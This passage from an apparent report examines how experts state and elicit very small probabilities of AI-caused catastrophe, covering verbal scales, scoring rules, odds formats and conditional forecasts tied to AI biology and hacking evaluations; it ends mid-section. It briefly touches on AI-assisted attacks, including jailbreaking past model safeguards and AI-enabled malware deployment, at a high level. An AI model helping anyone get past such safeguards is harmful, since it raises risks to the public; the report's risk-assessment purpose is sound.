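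Best estimates varied much more for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" (a standard deviation of about 21 points) than for "likely" and "very likely" (about 13). When people saw the terms without a surrounding sentence, they gave "almost no chance" a higher probability than the official 1–5%. Both findings are a problem for anyone writing about rare disasters. Safety claims mostly use negative terms from the bottom of the scale, where readers seem to agree least.

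The people who write intelligence reports don't always share the official meanings either. Ho, Budescu, Dhami and David Mandel studied a small group of Canadian intelligence analysts and checked the results on a small group of British ones. According to Wintle and colleagues, Ho's team concluded that analysts' ideas of the terms "simply do not match those of the organizational lexicons". Mandel found a better match in another study, which compared people's interpretations with the meanings intended by a Canadian intelligence unit that used nine categories. Because the groups of analysts were so small, it is hard to know how common the mismatch is.

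One remedy is to change the official ranges to fit ordinary usage. Budescu and colleagues derived new boundaries from the American answers in the large survey and tested them on the British and Australian answers. Consistency was around 40%, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own boundaries. Redefining the words helped about as much as printing numbers beside them. But ordinary readers take "very unlikely" to cover a much wider range than 0–10%, so a scale based on their usage would be even worse at describing a 1% risk.

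People also interpret a probability word differently depending on the event it describes. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the example that "a good chance" of being assaulted sounds more probable to most people than "a good chance" of rain. A fixed scale can't fully prevent this, and the problem is likely to arise in a report that discusses both software bugs and mass casualties.

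### The accuracy lost by rounding

Even if every reader knew the official ranges, a word would still be less precise than most forecasts. Friedman and colleagues measured the loss with 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which ran in US government forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015. The 1,832 forecasters had given numerical probabilities for 380 questions about world politics. The researchers then:

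1. scored the original forecasts with the squared penalty;
2. replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the band it fell in, so that "even chance" became 50%;
3. scored the rounded forecasts and calculated the percentage increase in the penalty for each question.

They repeated this for several sets of bands. One set had three bands, for low, moderate and high confidence. Another had two, for phrases such as "we assess", which imply only that a claim is probably true. The table shows the average increase in the penalty.

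| Forecasters | Official US terms | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |
| Everyone | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |

Using the official US probability terms barely reduced ordinary forecasters' accuracy. Cruder wording reduced it considerably, and superforecasters lost the most accuracy with every set of bands. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 categories.

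The enormous percentage increases for superforecasters can mislead when the original penalty is tiny. If a superforecaster gives an event a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to 3%, the middle of the lowest US band, raises the penalty to 0.0009. Rounding it to 7%, the middle of the lowest of seven equal bands, raises the penalty to about 0.005, which is roughly 50 times the original but still tiny. The median increases are much smaller, at 1.7% for the official terms and 10.2% for seven equal bands.

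It is doubtful that precision near 0% and 100% helped most forecasters. When the researchers rounded everyone's most extreme forecasts into seven equal bands, the median penalty fell by 0.5%, probably because many of those forecasts were too confident, but for superforecasters it rose by 32.2%. A panel's distinction between a 1% and a 4% risk is therefore much more credible if its members have a good forecasting record.

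It isn't clear how far these results apply to forecasts about AI. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, while a question about a capability threshold may stay open for years. Nobody in the study answered in words, so the study doesn't show how people would forecast if they could only use words. The calculation also assumes that every reader interprets a word as the middle of its band. Since real readers don't all do this, the loss is probably greater by the time a forecast reaches them.

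The squared penalty is also a poor measure of the harm from rounding when the event is a catastrophe. Reporting r instead of one's actual belief q adds (r − q)² to the expected penalty. Someone who believes the probability is 0.3% and reports 3% adds only about 0.0007, but anyone who uses the report to calculate expected deaths gets a figure ten times too high.

### The case for words

The usual argument for using words instead of numbers is that numbers imply more precision than the evidence supports. The UK government gives this reason for using words, since most intelligence judgements aren't based on quantitative data. Mark Lowenthal, in an intelligence textbook that Friedman and colleagues quote, asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction".

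A bare "63%" can mislead, as the argument says, but an expert who is unsure can give a rounded number or a range. A range such as "10% to 40%" shows the reader how unsure the expert is, which "unlikely" does only if the reader has the table to hand. Official words also require a numerical judgement, since a British analyst has to put the probability at roughly 55–75% before writing "likely". Lowenthal's question can be answered empirically. Greater conviction is informative if events that people rate at 70% happen more often than those they rate at 60%, and in the tournament even untrained forecasters did worse when the researchers discarded such differences. With seven bands, however, the loss was so small that a number rounded to the nearest 5% would probably be precise enough for these forecasters.

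Words are also easier to produce. *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* reports experiments in which people tended to use words for uncertainty about their own knowledge but preferred numbers for uncertainty about how outcomes are distributed. The difference shrank greatly when the experimenters held the precision of the uncertainty constant. People seem to want the option of being vague, which a numerical range also allows. Experts don't need to be good at mathematics to use numbers, either. In the tournament, neither education nor numeracy predicted who could make fine distinctions once the researchers had controlled for forecasting skill, but an hour of training in probability helped.

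Some experts may refuse to give a number at all, especially for a catastrophe. From 2004 to 2011, analysts in Alan Barnes's Canadian intelligence unit put scores out of ten beside their words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". They objected at first that numbers would look like scientific measurements. According to Barnes, whose account Wintle and colleagues summarise, they got used to the numbers and paid more attention to their judgements. If an expert still refuses, an interviewer can accept a word, show the expert its official range and ask whether that range is right. The answer is less precise than a percentage but much better than no answer.

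Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that a vague word doesn't always protect a forecaster's reputation. When a forecaster gave an event a low probability, a number was better for the forecaster's credibility if the event happened, and a word was better if it didn't. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference.

In the same experiments, words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, and numbers did the reverse. Wintle and colleagues cite an earlier study in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as one whose success was "quite uncertain", though other people had assigned the two phrases the same probability. A developer could likewise use the same estimate to reassure readers that a catastrophe is "very unlikely" or worry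 them by saying there is "some possibility" of one. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to consider stating the chances of both outcomes, such as dying and surviving.

It is sensible to print both words and numbers, since each has uses. Budescu recommends giving a numerical range every time one of the words appears, and letting authors narrow it when they know more. If "likely" meant 60–85% by default, an author with good evidence could write "likely (65–75%)". Where there is enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a range or a full distribution without the words. Printing the range in brackets takes up a little space, but the experiments suggest that readers won't look it up elsewhere.

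### Words in developers' reports

AI developers have no shared scale of this kind. Anthropic has described the overall risk from its models as "very low" in its risk reports, but the phrase has no agreed numerical range and is not in any of the three official likelihood scales. The IPCC's guidance uses it as a level of confidence. A reader who knows climate reports could therefore think "very low" describes the strength of the evidence, which would make Anthropic's statement much less reassuring.

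"Very low" may also be a judgement about what is acceptable. People call a 1% chance of rain very low, but few would say the same of a 1% chance that a plane will crash. If the writer has taken the severity of the harm into account, the phrase mixes a probability with a decision about how much risk to tolerate, and regulators may want to make that decision themselves.

OpenAI also gave no probability range when it used "cannot rule out" about Astra. Government assessments are easier to interpret. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, intelligence analysts should use the yardstick and explain any other wording for probability. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged it "highly likely" that AI would make hostile actors more efficient and "unlikely" that it would change their basic aims. If the Centre was following the yardstick, those terms meant about 80–90%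 and about 25–35% respectively. Many readers would be surprised that "unlikely" allowed for a chance of nearly one in three. Developers could easily adopt the same rule by choosing a published scale or publishing their own.

### A rise from 0.3% to 1.5%

Suppose experts put the annual risk of a catastrophe at 0.3%, and at 1.5% once AI reaches some level of ability, as in a Forecasting Research Institute study of human-caused epidemics. For an event that would kill 100,000 people, the expected toll rises from 300 deaths a year to 1,500, an increase a government would want to know about. For each scale, the table shows the narrowest main term that fits these risks over one year and over ten. The ten-year figures assume that the risk is the same every year and independent between years.

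| | US Directive 203 | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% in one year | No term | Remote chance | Exceptionally unlikely |
| 1.5% in one year | Almost no chance | Remote chance | Very unlikely |
| 3% in ten years | Almost no chance | Remote chance | Very unlikely |
| 14% in ten years | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |

If the annual risk rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, a British assessment would call it a "remote chance" both before and after, which hides the fivefold increase. The US scale starts at 1%, so it has no term for 0.3%. An analyst using it would probably describe both risks as "almost no chance".

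IPCC authors can show that the risk has risen by changing "exceptionally unlikely" to "very unlikely", but readers can't tell by how much. The same change could describe a rise from 0.9% to 1.1% or from 0.01% to 9%. Because the terms' ranges overlap, an author could also write "very unlikely" both times without breaking any rule about them.

Over ten years, the higher risk grows to 14%, which changes the wording on all three scales. A developer can therefore make the same danger sound smaller by reporting it one year at a time. A report that calls a risk "very low" should give both the probability and the period it covers. If the next report uses the same phrase, readers need the new probability to know whether anything has changed.

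## Questions about very small probabilities

Replacing "very low" with a number only helps if the expert has a number to give, and many people don't for probabilities below 1%. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, a research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, says most of the evidence about how to forecast comes from questions whose true answer is between 20% and 80%. Forecasts of catastrophe are often far outside that range, like the 0.3% a year for a human-caused epidemic.

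### Where percentages run out

Some percentage forms can't record small probabilities. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* asked people how likely an avalanche was at each official danger level. The slider accepted only whole numbers from 0 to 100, so anyone who thought the probability was 0.4% had to enter 0 or 1. Some people instead gave a number of avalanches per 100 slopes or per 100 days, but their sliders had the same limit.

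A forecast of 0% is ambiguous even when forecasters can enter decimals. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, some superforecasters gave a probability of exactly 0% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They may have thought this was impossible or rounded down from one in a million.

People also favor round numbers. In interviews for *Responses to provision of personalised cancer risk information*, members of the public said what level of risk they would call high. Their answers ranged from 0.5% to 60%, but more than half were 10%, 20%, 5% or 1%, and over half of the interviewees couldn't clearly explain their choice. One was reassured that her own risk was "not even 1%". This evidence is indirect, because the interviewees were setting a threshold rather than making a forecast. But someone who treats 1% as the smallest number worth naming will probably give that answer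 whether the risk is 0.2% or 0.002%.

Which probabilities seem small also depends on the scale. Karger recalls a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Khan said she was optimistic and answered about 15%.

Asking about a rare event may inflate the probability forecasters give it. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that people usually ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight once prompted to think about them.

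### Why scores barely separate 0.1% from 0.01%

Forecasters could learn from their scores if the scores distinguished good answers from bad ones. The Brier score is the squared penalty, and the logarithmic score, also a proper scoring rule, is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For both, lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 0.1% and another gives it 0.01%:

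| | Penalty for 0.1% | Penalty for 0.01% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, event doesn't happen | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 | 0.000001 |
| Brier, event happens | 0.998 | 0.9998 | 0.002 |
| Logarithmic, event doesn't happen | 0.0010 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
| Logarithmic, event happens | 6.9 | 9.2 | 2.3 |

If the true probability is 0.1%, reporting 0.01% adds only 0.0000008 to the expected Brier penalty. Reporting 51% when the true probability is 50% adds about 120 times as much. Under the logarithmic score, the tenfold error adds 0.0014, which is seven times the penalty for reporting 51% instead of 50%. The logarithmic score is therefore much better for rare events, but a forecaster who enters 0% gets an infinite penalty if the event happens, so the form has to forbid zero.

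Neither the logarithmic score nor the Brier score can make up for a lack of events. Suppose 100 independent events each have a true probability of 0.1%. There is a 90% chance that none of them happens, in which case a forecaster who said 0.01% every time beats one who correctly said 0.1%. With 2,500 such events, the correct forecaster would win about 92% of the time under the logarithmic score and 71% under the Brier score, but nobody can write that many independent questions about AI catastrophes.

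Giving rare events extra weight in the score doesn't solve this. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which compares estimates with counts of how often each event occurred, reports that extra weight on the rarest events also makes the result more sensitive to noise in the counts. A count of k events has a relative standard error of roughly 1/√k, or about 22% for 20 events and 14% for 50. An event with a true probability of 0.01% takes about 200,000 trials to happen 20 times.

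A quicker test is to ask about rare events with known rates. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million. Karger then mentioned that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, and Rodriguez changed the guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the answer is around 1 in 50,000, so the first guess was too low by a factor of at least 20 and the second by a factor of about 1.4. Questions like this can show which forecasters can tell 0.1% from 0.01%, although one lucky guess proves little and there is no known rate for AI-caused extinction.

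### The survey that asked twice

The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. For comparison, the institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%.

The institute then went back to the same group with a different form. It first showed people about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X".

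| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | Size of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

In a world of 8 billion people, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. The same people gave both answers, and a government weighing the cost of a safety rule against expected deaths could reach opposite conclusions depending on which one it used.

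The ratio between the two risks hardly changed, though. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes on the first form and 50% on the second. These are ratios of medians, so they don't describe any one person's answers, but the group's view of how AI compares with other dangers seems to have changed far less between forms than its view of how big the danger is.

### The odds or the examples?

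The second form changed the answer format and added a list of examples, so the survey doesn't show how much each change contributed. Respondents were also answering for the second time, and some may have taken the new form as a hint that their first answer was too high.

Odds affect how people perceive a risk. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, the study's measure of perceived risk was about 30 percentage points higher when people read a risk as "1 in x" than when they read the same risk as a percentage. With "x in 100", it was 11 points higher. If "1 in 1,000" feels bigger than 0.1%, someone who wants to express a faint risk may choose a larger X, which would lower the stated probability, as in the survey. But this effect seems far too small to explain a 600,000-fold drop, and the study's results suggest that it shrinks for risks near 0.1%. According to Pighin et al. (2023),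 nearly all the evidence on this format also comes from hypothetical scenarios.

Some people may have misread the odds. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023) warn in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* that readers may think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. Anyone who made this mistake in the survey would have entered a large X to express a high risk.

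The list of examples probably had a larger effect. When the institute repeated the survey without the rarest examples, several people just chose the lowest probability on the new list. Karger isn't sure how to interpret their answers. These people may be badly calibrated, or they may only mean that the risk is very low, in which case nobody should use their numbers in a calculation.

The closest thing to a clean test is three experiments by Persoskie and Downs (2015), in *Experimental tests of risk ladders in the elicitation of perceived likelihood*. Participants estimated the likelihood of unlikely hazards on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000", with and without a list of comparison risks. The scale strongly affected the answers, and the list didn't weaken that effect. The list did reduce gross overestimates of rare events, while estimates for more common hazards changed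 less.

A clean version of the institute's survey would use people who hadn't seen the question before and randomly give each of them one of four forms:

- percentages without examples
- percentages with examples
- odds without examples
- odds with the same examples

The examples should match the answer format, so that the lightning example reads 0.0003% on one form and 1 in 300,000 on the other. Comparing versions of the two forms without examples would isolate the effect of asking for odds instead of percentages. Extra groups could get lists of examples that stop at 1 in 1,000 or continue to 1 in a billion. If the median answer shifts with the end of the list, people are mostly anchoring on it. Everyone should also estimate the probabilities of a few rare events with known rates, because otherwise the experiment would show how much each form changes people's answers but not whether it makes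 them more accurate.

### Would experts shift as much?

As of September 2024, the institute hadn't tried the second form on experts or superforecasters. People who expect a smaller shift argue that most of the experts had already formed a view on extinction, and that superforecasters are comfortable with both percentages and odds. Sceptics can accept all of this and still worry, because even a drop much smaller than 600,000-fold would transform the debate about AI risk. If superforecasters' answers fell only 1,000-fold, their median for AI-caused extinction would go from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000. A 10,000-fold drop would take the AI experts' median from 3% to about 1 in 330,000.

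The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 short-term tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and that both did substantially better than educated members of the public. Superforecasters' most extreme forecasts also became less accurate when Friedman and colleagues rounded them. But forecasters who can tell 1% from 4% may not be able to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million.

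The tournament's debates don't settle the matter either. Over several months of argument, the superforecasters' median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the experts' fell from 6% to 3%. These changes are small next to the public's, but nobody changed the format during the tournament. The public's answers might have been just as steady if the institute had kept asking for percentages.

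The size of the shift probably depends on what people meant by their first answer. In a later project described by Rodriguez and Harris, 22 people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on AI risk. The worried group put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptical group at 0.1%. Someone who had defended 25% for that long would be very unlikely to write "1 in a million" because of a list. But a sceptic's 0.1% may just mean "tiny", and could easily become 1 in 100,000. If so, switching to odds would mainly widen the gap between the two groups.

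### Comparing the remedies

There is little evidence that any remedy makes experts' forecasts of rare events more accurate. In 2023 the institute planned to test whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the truth. A year later, Karger described an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov in which some formats were producing more accurate low-probability forecasts than others. Only a few hundred people had taken part, and Karger didn't know whether the result would hold.

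Frequencies such as "3 in 10,000" avoid decimals, and Schneider and colleagues suggest that they may work better than percentages below 1%. But that advice is about communicating risks, and frequencies can be hard to produce. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes asking doctors in the Netherlands to imagine 100 patients with a particular form of oesophageal cancer. The doctors found this very difficult or even impossible because the disease is so rare there. To give a forecast as a frequency out of 10,000, an AI expert would have to imagine 10,000 versions of the next decade.

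A logarithmic scale gives each power of ten the same space. *The Improbability Scale* proposes using −log₁₀(p), so that a certain event scores 0 and a 1-in-1,000 event scores 3. Rolling a seven with two dice scores 0.8, and winning the Powerball lottery scores 8.1. The public's two medians for extinction score 1.3 and 7.2. The paper includes no experiment testing the scale. The designer also has to decide where the scale ends, which could affect the answers because people who aren't sure may well drift towards the middle, as they drift towards equal shares with bins. The middle is 1 in 100,000 on a slider from 0 to 10 and 1 in 100 on one from 0 to 4.

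Ranking against known rare events has better support, but the evidence is mixed. Persoskie and Downs found that it reduced gross overestimates, but they found no improvement in how well people's numbers agreed with their own ratings of the same risks on other scales. The probabilities in the list also have to be right. *The Improbability Scale* puts the chance of being struck by lightning in a given year at about 1 in 250,000. If a tenth of those struck die, the lifetime chance of dying that way is roughly 1 in 31,000, about ten times the figure in the institute's survey. Each example needs a source and a time period, and the list should extend well past any plausible answer so that its last entry doesn't become the default.

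Stan Pinsent, commenting on Morris, suggested asking for the order of magnitude first. The expert chooses between, say, "1 in 10 to 1 in 100" and "1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000", and then narrows the range. This doesn't require the expert to know anything about lightning. The method has no experimental support yet, and the ranges are bins, so partition dependence is likely to affect the choice.

Breaking the event into steps spares experts from estimating a tiny probability directly. Suppose an expert estimates a 20% chance that a capable group attempts a certain AI-assisted attack this year, a 10% chance that it gets past the model's safeguards if it tries, a 20% chance that it then breaks into its target, and a 5% chance that the break-in leads to mass casualties. The product is 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. Each answer is in a range that people can express. But errors multiply too, so if every answer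 is 1.5 times too high, the product is about five times too high.

*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) tests this method on strategic decisions in politics, consumer products and sports. Participants forecast each decision directly and also answered questions about its parts, such as how likely success would have to be before the decision-maker acted. They answered in steps of 10%, so the experiment can't show how well the method works for a risk of 0.1%.

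Splitting an event into alternative routes can lower forecasts, because people judge an outcome less likely once they see the low probability of each route to it. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the original experiments and found that much of this effect came from a small group of people who gave extremely low answers. Software can add up the probabilities for the expert. For example, ten routes with a 2% chance each add up to 20% if only one of them can happen.

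Splitting can also reveal that people are picturing the wrong event. The tournament's definition of extinction allowed for up to 5,000 survivors, so about 99.99994% of people would have to die. In another comment on Morris's post, Vasco Grilo guessed that many forecasters were thinking of losses between 99% and 99.99%, and proposed asking about several levels of loss in between.

For a harm with identifiable stages, like the cyberattack, breaking the question into steps looks like the best of these options, because experts may know something about each stage. The interviewer should also ask for the overall probability directly. If the expert says 1% and the steps give 0.02%, averaging the two would hide the inconsistency. The expert may have left some routes to the harm out of the steps, or may have said 1% only because it sounded small.

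## Questions that link a test result to later harm

Breaking a cyberattack into steps already relies on *conditional forecasts*, which are probabilities of one event given that another has occurred. A 10% chance that an attack gets past a model's safeguards applies only if someone attempts the attack. The same format can connect a test result, which people may see within months, to harm that may come years later or never. For example, researchers could ask forecasters, "If a model passes this virology test in early 2026, how likely is a human-caused epidemic in 2028?"

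For a harm H and a condition C, the definition is:

P(H | C) = P(H and C) / P(C)

An expert who thinks there is a 40% chance that a model passes the test, and a 0.2% chance that it passes and an epidemic happens, should put the chance of an epidemic if the model passes at 0.2/40, or 0.5%.

### What else the condition implies

The definition does not require the pass to cause the epidemic. An expert may treat "if models pass this test" as evidence about the wider world, reasoning that if a model passes that soon, AI must be advancing quickly, other developers are probably close behind, and the models of 2028 will be better still.

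Suppose an expert expects AI progress to be either fast or slow:

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that a model passes the test | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of the harm | 1% | 0.1% |

Suppose also that the tested ability makes no difference to the harm, so that within each column the harm is equally likely with or without a pass. Keeping the ability out of models would then remove none of the danger. The expert should still give a 0.80% chance of harm if a model passes and 0.18% if none does, because a pass raises the chance of fast progress from 30% to 77%. From these forecasts, a reader could easily and wrongly conclude that the ability more than quadruples the risk and that keeping it out of models would remove most of the danger.

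Whether this is a problem depends on how the forecast will be used. A regulator who has just seen a model pass the test and wants to know how worried to be needs the 0.80%. A regulator deciding whether to forbid the ability needs a comparison in which only the ability differs. For that purpose, the question could describe two worlds that are identical on the day of the test, except that a model in one of them has the ability. If the question doesn't specify the comparison, some experts will probably answer one version and some the other, and the median will mix their answers.

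### Coherence and scoring

A person's conditional and unconditional answers have to fit together:

P(H) = P(C) × P(H | C) + [1 − P(C)] × P(H | not C)

Suppose an expert puts the risk of harm at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if a model passes the test. To be consistent, the expert can give a pass at most a 20% chance (0.3/1.5), because cases where the model passes can't contribute more than the overall risk. If the expert gives a pass a 50% chance, the answers contradict each other, since those cases alone would contribute 0.75%. Software can catch this while the expert is filling in the form, but only if the form also asks for the probability of a pass.

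Forecasts of harm that depend on a test result are hard to score. If the result never occurs, nobody can score the forecast, and an expert who expects this has little reason to think hard about the answer. If developers respond to a 1.5% forecast of harm by adding safeguards, nobody will observe what would have happened without them. Even when the test result does occur, a 1.5% forecast is as hard to score as any other small probability. Forecasts of the test result itself are much easier to score, which is another reason to ask for them.

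### A virology test and the risk of an epidemic

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) put questions like these to 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They asked for the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and then for the same risk under various suppositions about AI, thirteen of which were about AI abilities. One of these thirteen was that in the first quarter of 2026 a model matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting experiments. The table gives some of the experts' median forecasts, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

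| Supposition | Median annual risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards and mandatory screening | 0.4% |

Several other abilities produced increases of about the same size, and the generalists' results were similar to the experts'.

The order of the second and third rows seems surprising, because the median risk is slightly lower for the influenza supposition than for the test result. Half of all non-experts being able to make a live virus would be far more alarming than a model doing well on a test, which matters mainly as a sign that something like this may be coming. The order may be an artifact of using medians, and some experts may have taken an early pass on the test as a sign of much greater abilities by 2028. Experts may also have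 raised their estimates about four- or fivefold for any worrying supposition, in which case the 1.5% has little to do with this particular test.

The safeguards in the last row include protection against jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) and a legal requirement for companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Together they remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the influenza supposition adds. However, a world with such a law also differs from one without it in other ways. Its governments may take biological risks more seriously, which would lower the risk, or they may have passed the law after a near miss, which would suggest a higher risk. A government that wants to know what the law itself would achieve should ask experts to ignore what the law's existence implies about the rest of the world.

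The institute charts these medians with 95% confidence intervals, which show how precisely a sample of this size determines the median, not how much the experts disagreed. In a later survey, a different panel answered nearly the same baseline question, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. If the 2025 panel was anything like this, its disagreement about the baseline was much larger than the fivefold rise. The rise could still be meaningful, because an expert who goes from 0.01% to 0.05% and another who goes from 1% to 5% agree that the condition makes the harm five times as likely. Organisers should therefore calculate each expert's ratio and report the median and spread of those ratios.

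The condition turned out to be easy to score. Most participants didn't expect a model to match the top team until after 2030. The institute, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, then found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The institute thinks models had probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. To be consistent, an expert who had answered 0.3% and 1.5% should have moved to about 1.5% on hearing about o3, unless the news also changed their view of how much the test matters.

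The later panel's median for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though o3 had by then matched the virologists and the question was slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. The two panels had different members, and some of the second may not have known about o3, so these results don't prove that anyone was inconsistent. But a government that had planned for experts to quintuple their estimate once models passed the test would have been wrong.

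### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

The later survey was about an experiment that tested a more direct link between AI and harm. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI-driven biology, ran a trial to see how much language models help novices in a real laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models without safety classifiers (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The participants had eight weeks to complete three core tasks that stand in for the main stages of producing a virus.

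Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete all three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the medians:

| | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
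| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the respondents, this order held more than 75% of the time, but none of the differences they tested between groups was statistically significant. The trial's designers also overestimated the success rates. They planned its size assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed with the internet and 40.4% with language models.

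The overall forecast of 27% was clearly too high. It implies about 21 successes among the 77 people with language models, but there were 4. The results do not rule out the forecast that language models would multiply the success rate by 2.3. Both groups had so few successes that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that language models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

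The choice of question affects who looks like the best forecaster. Superforecasters came closest on both success rates. The virologists greatly overestimated how often the novices would succeed, but the ratio of their two median forecasts, 1.3, is closest to both the actual ratio and the pooled estimate. With 17 virologists, this could easily be luck. Still, a risk model that multiplies an existing risk by the effect of AI needs the ratio, and its builders might have picked the wrong experts by judging them only on their success-rate forecasts.

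"Completed all three tasks" was also a coarse measure. People with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A question about how far participants would get might have made the forecasters look more accurate and given more information about the models.

### How the trial changed forecasts of harm

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents learned the trial's results, saw each other's forecasts and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people whose forecasts of the trial had been most accurate, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Respondents made much larger cuts to their forecasts of whether novices could complete a full virus-making procedure, which makes sense if they thought laboratory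 skill was only one of the things an attacker would need to cause an epidemic.

Their conditional forecasts are consistent with this. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median forecast of the risk was 0.3% if 5% of the people with language models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. A tenfold increase in the success rate raised the median forecast about fourfold. The trial's result is a better condition than a benchmark score because someone could rerun the trial and it measures what people can do with a model's help.

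In the second survey, respondents' estimates of the outbreak risk were also much closer together. They had seen both the trial results and the other forecasts, so nobody can tell how much of the narrowing came from the evidence and how much from people moving towards the group. Their forecasts of a 2026 repeat were even closer together. The median forecast was a 7% success rate with language models, and the middle half of answers fell between 6% and 7.5%. That 1.5-point range is only slightly more than the 1.3 points that one extra success adds in a group of 77 people.

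This agreement may not last. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports on the participants' conversations with the models. The mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong materials, and newer models' advice was more accurate. If bad advice was a major reason for the disappointing result, a repeat with current models could find a considerably bigger effect than the respondents expected.

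### Turning a benchmark level into a model parameter

Trials like this are slow and expensive, and developers release new models every few months. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, therefore asks experts to translate benchmark results into numbers for a risk model. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues tried this for one parameter in a two-hour online workshop, reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025).

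In the scenario, a criminal group uses targeted phishing emails to get into a large company's systems, installs malware, and steals data or money. The model contains three quantities (the number of such groups, their attempts per year and the damage per successful attack) and three probabilities, each conditional on success at the earlier steps. The workshop covered only the probability that the group creates and deploys working malware. Professional forecasters had earlier estimated this probability at 25% without AI.

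The experts considered five hacking exercises from the Cybench benchmark, ordered by how long the fastest human team had needed, from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each exercise, they had to assume it was the hardest one the criminals' language model could solve, then estimate the chance of success. They also had to assume that the criminals had full access to the model, so their estimates don't account for any protection from safeguards.

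The workshop followed the IDEA protocol, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Each exercise took 15 minutes:

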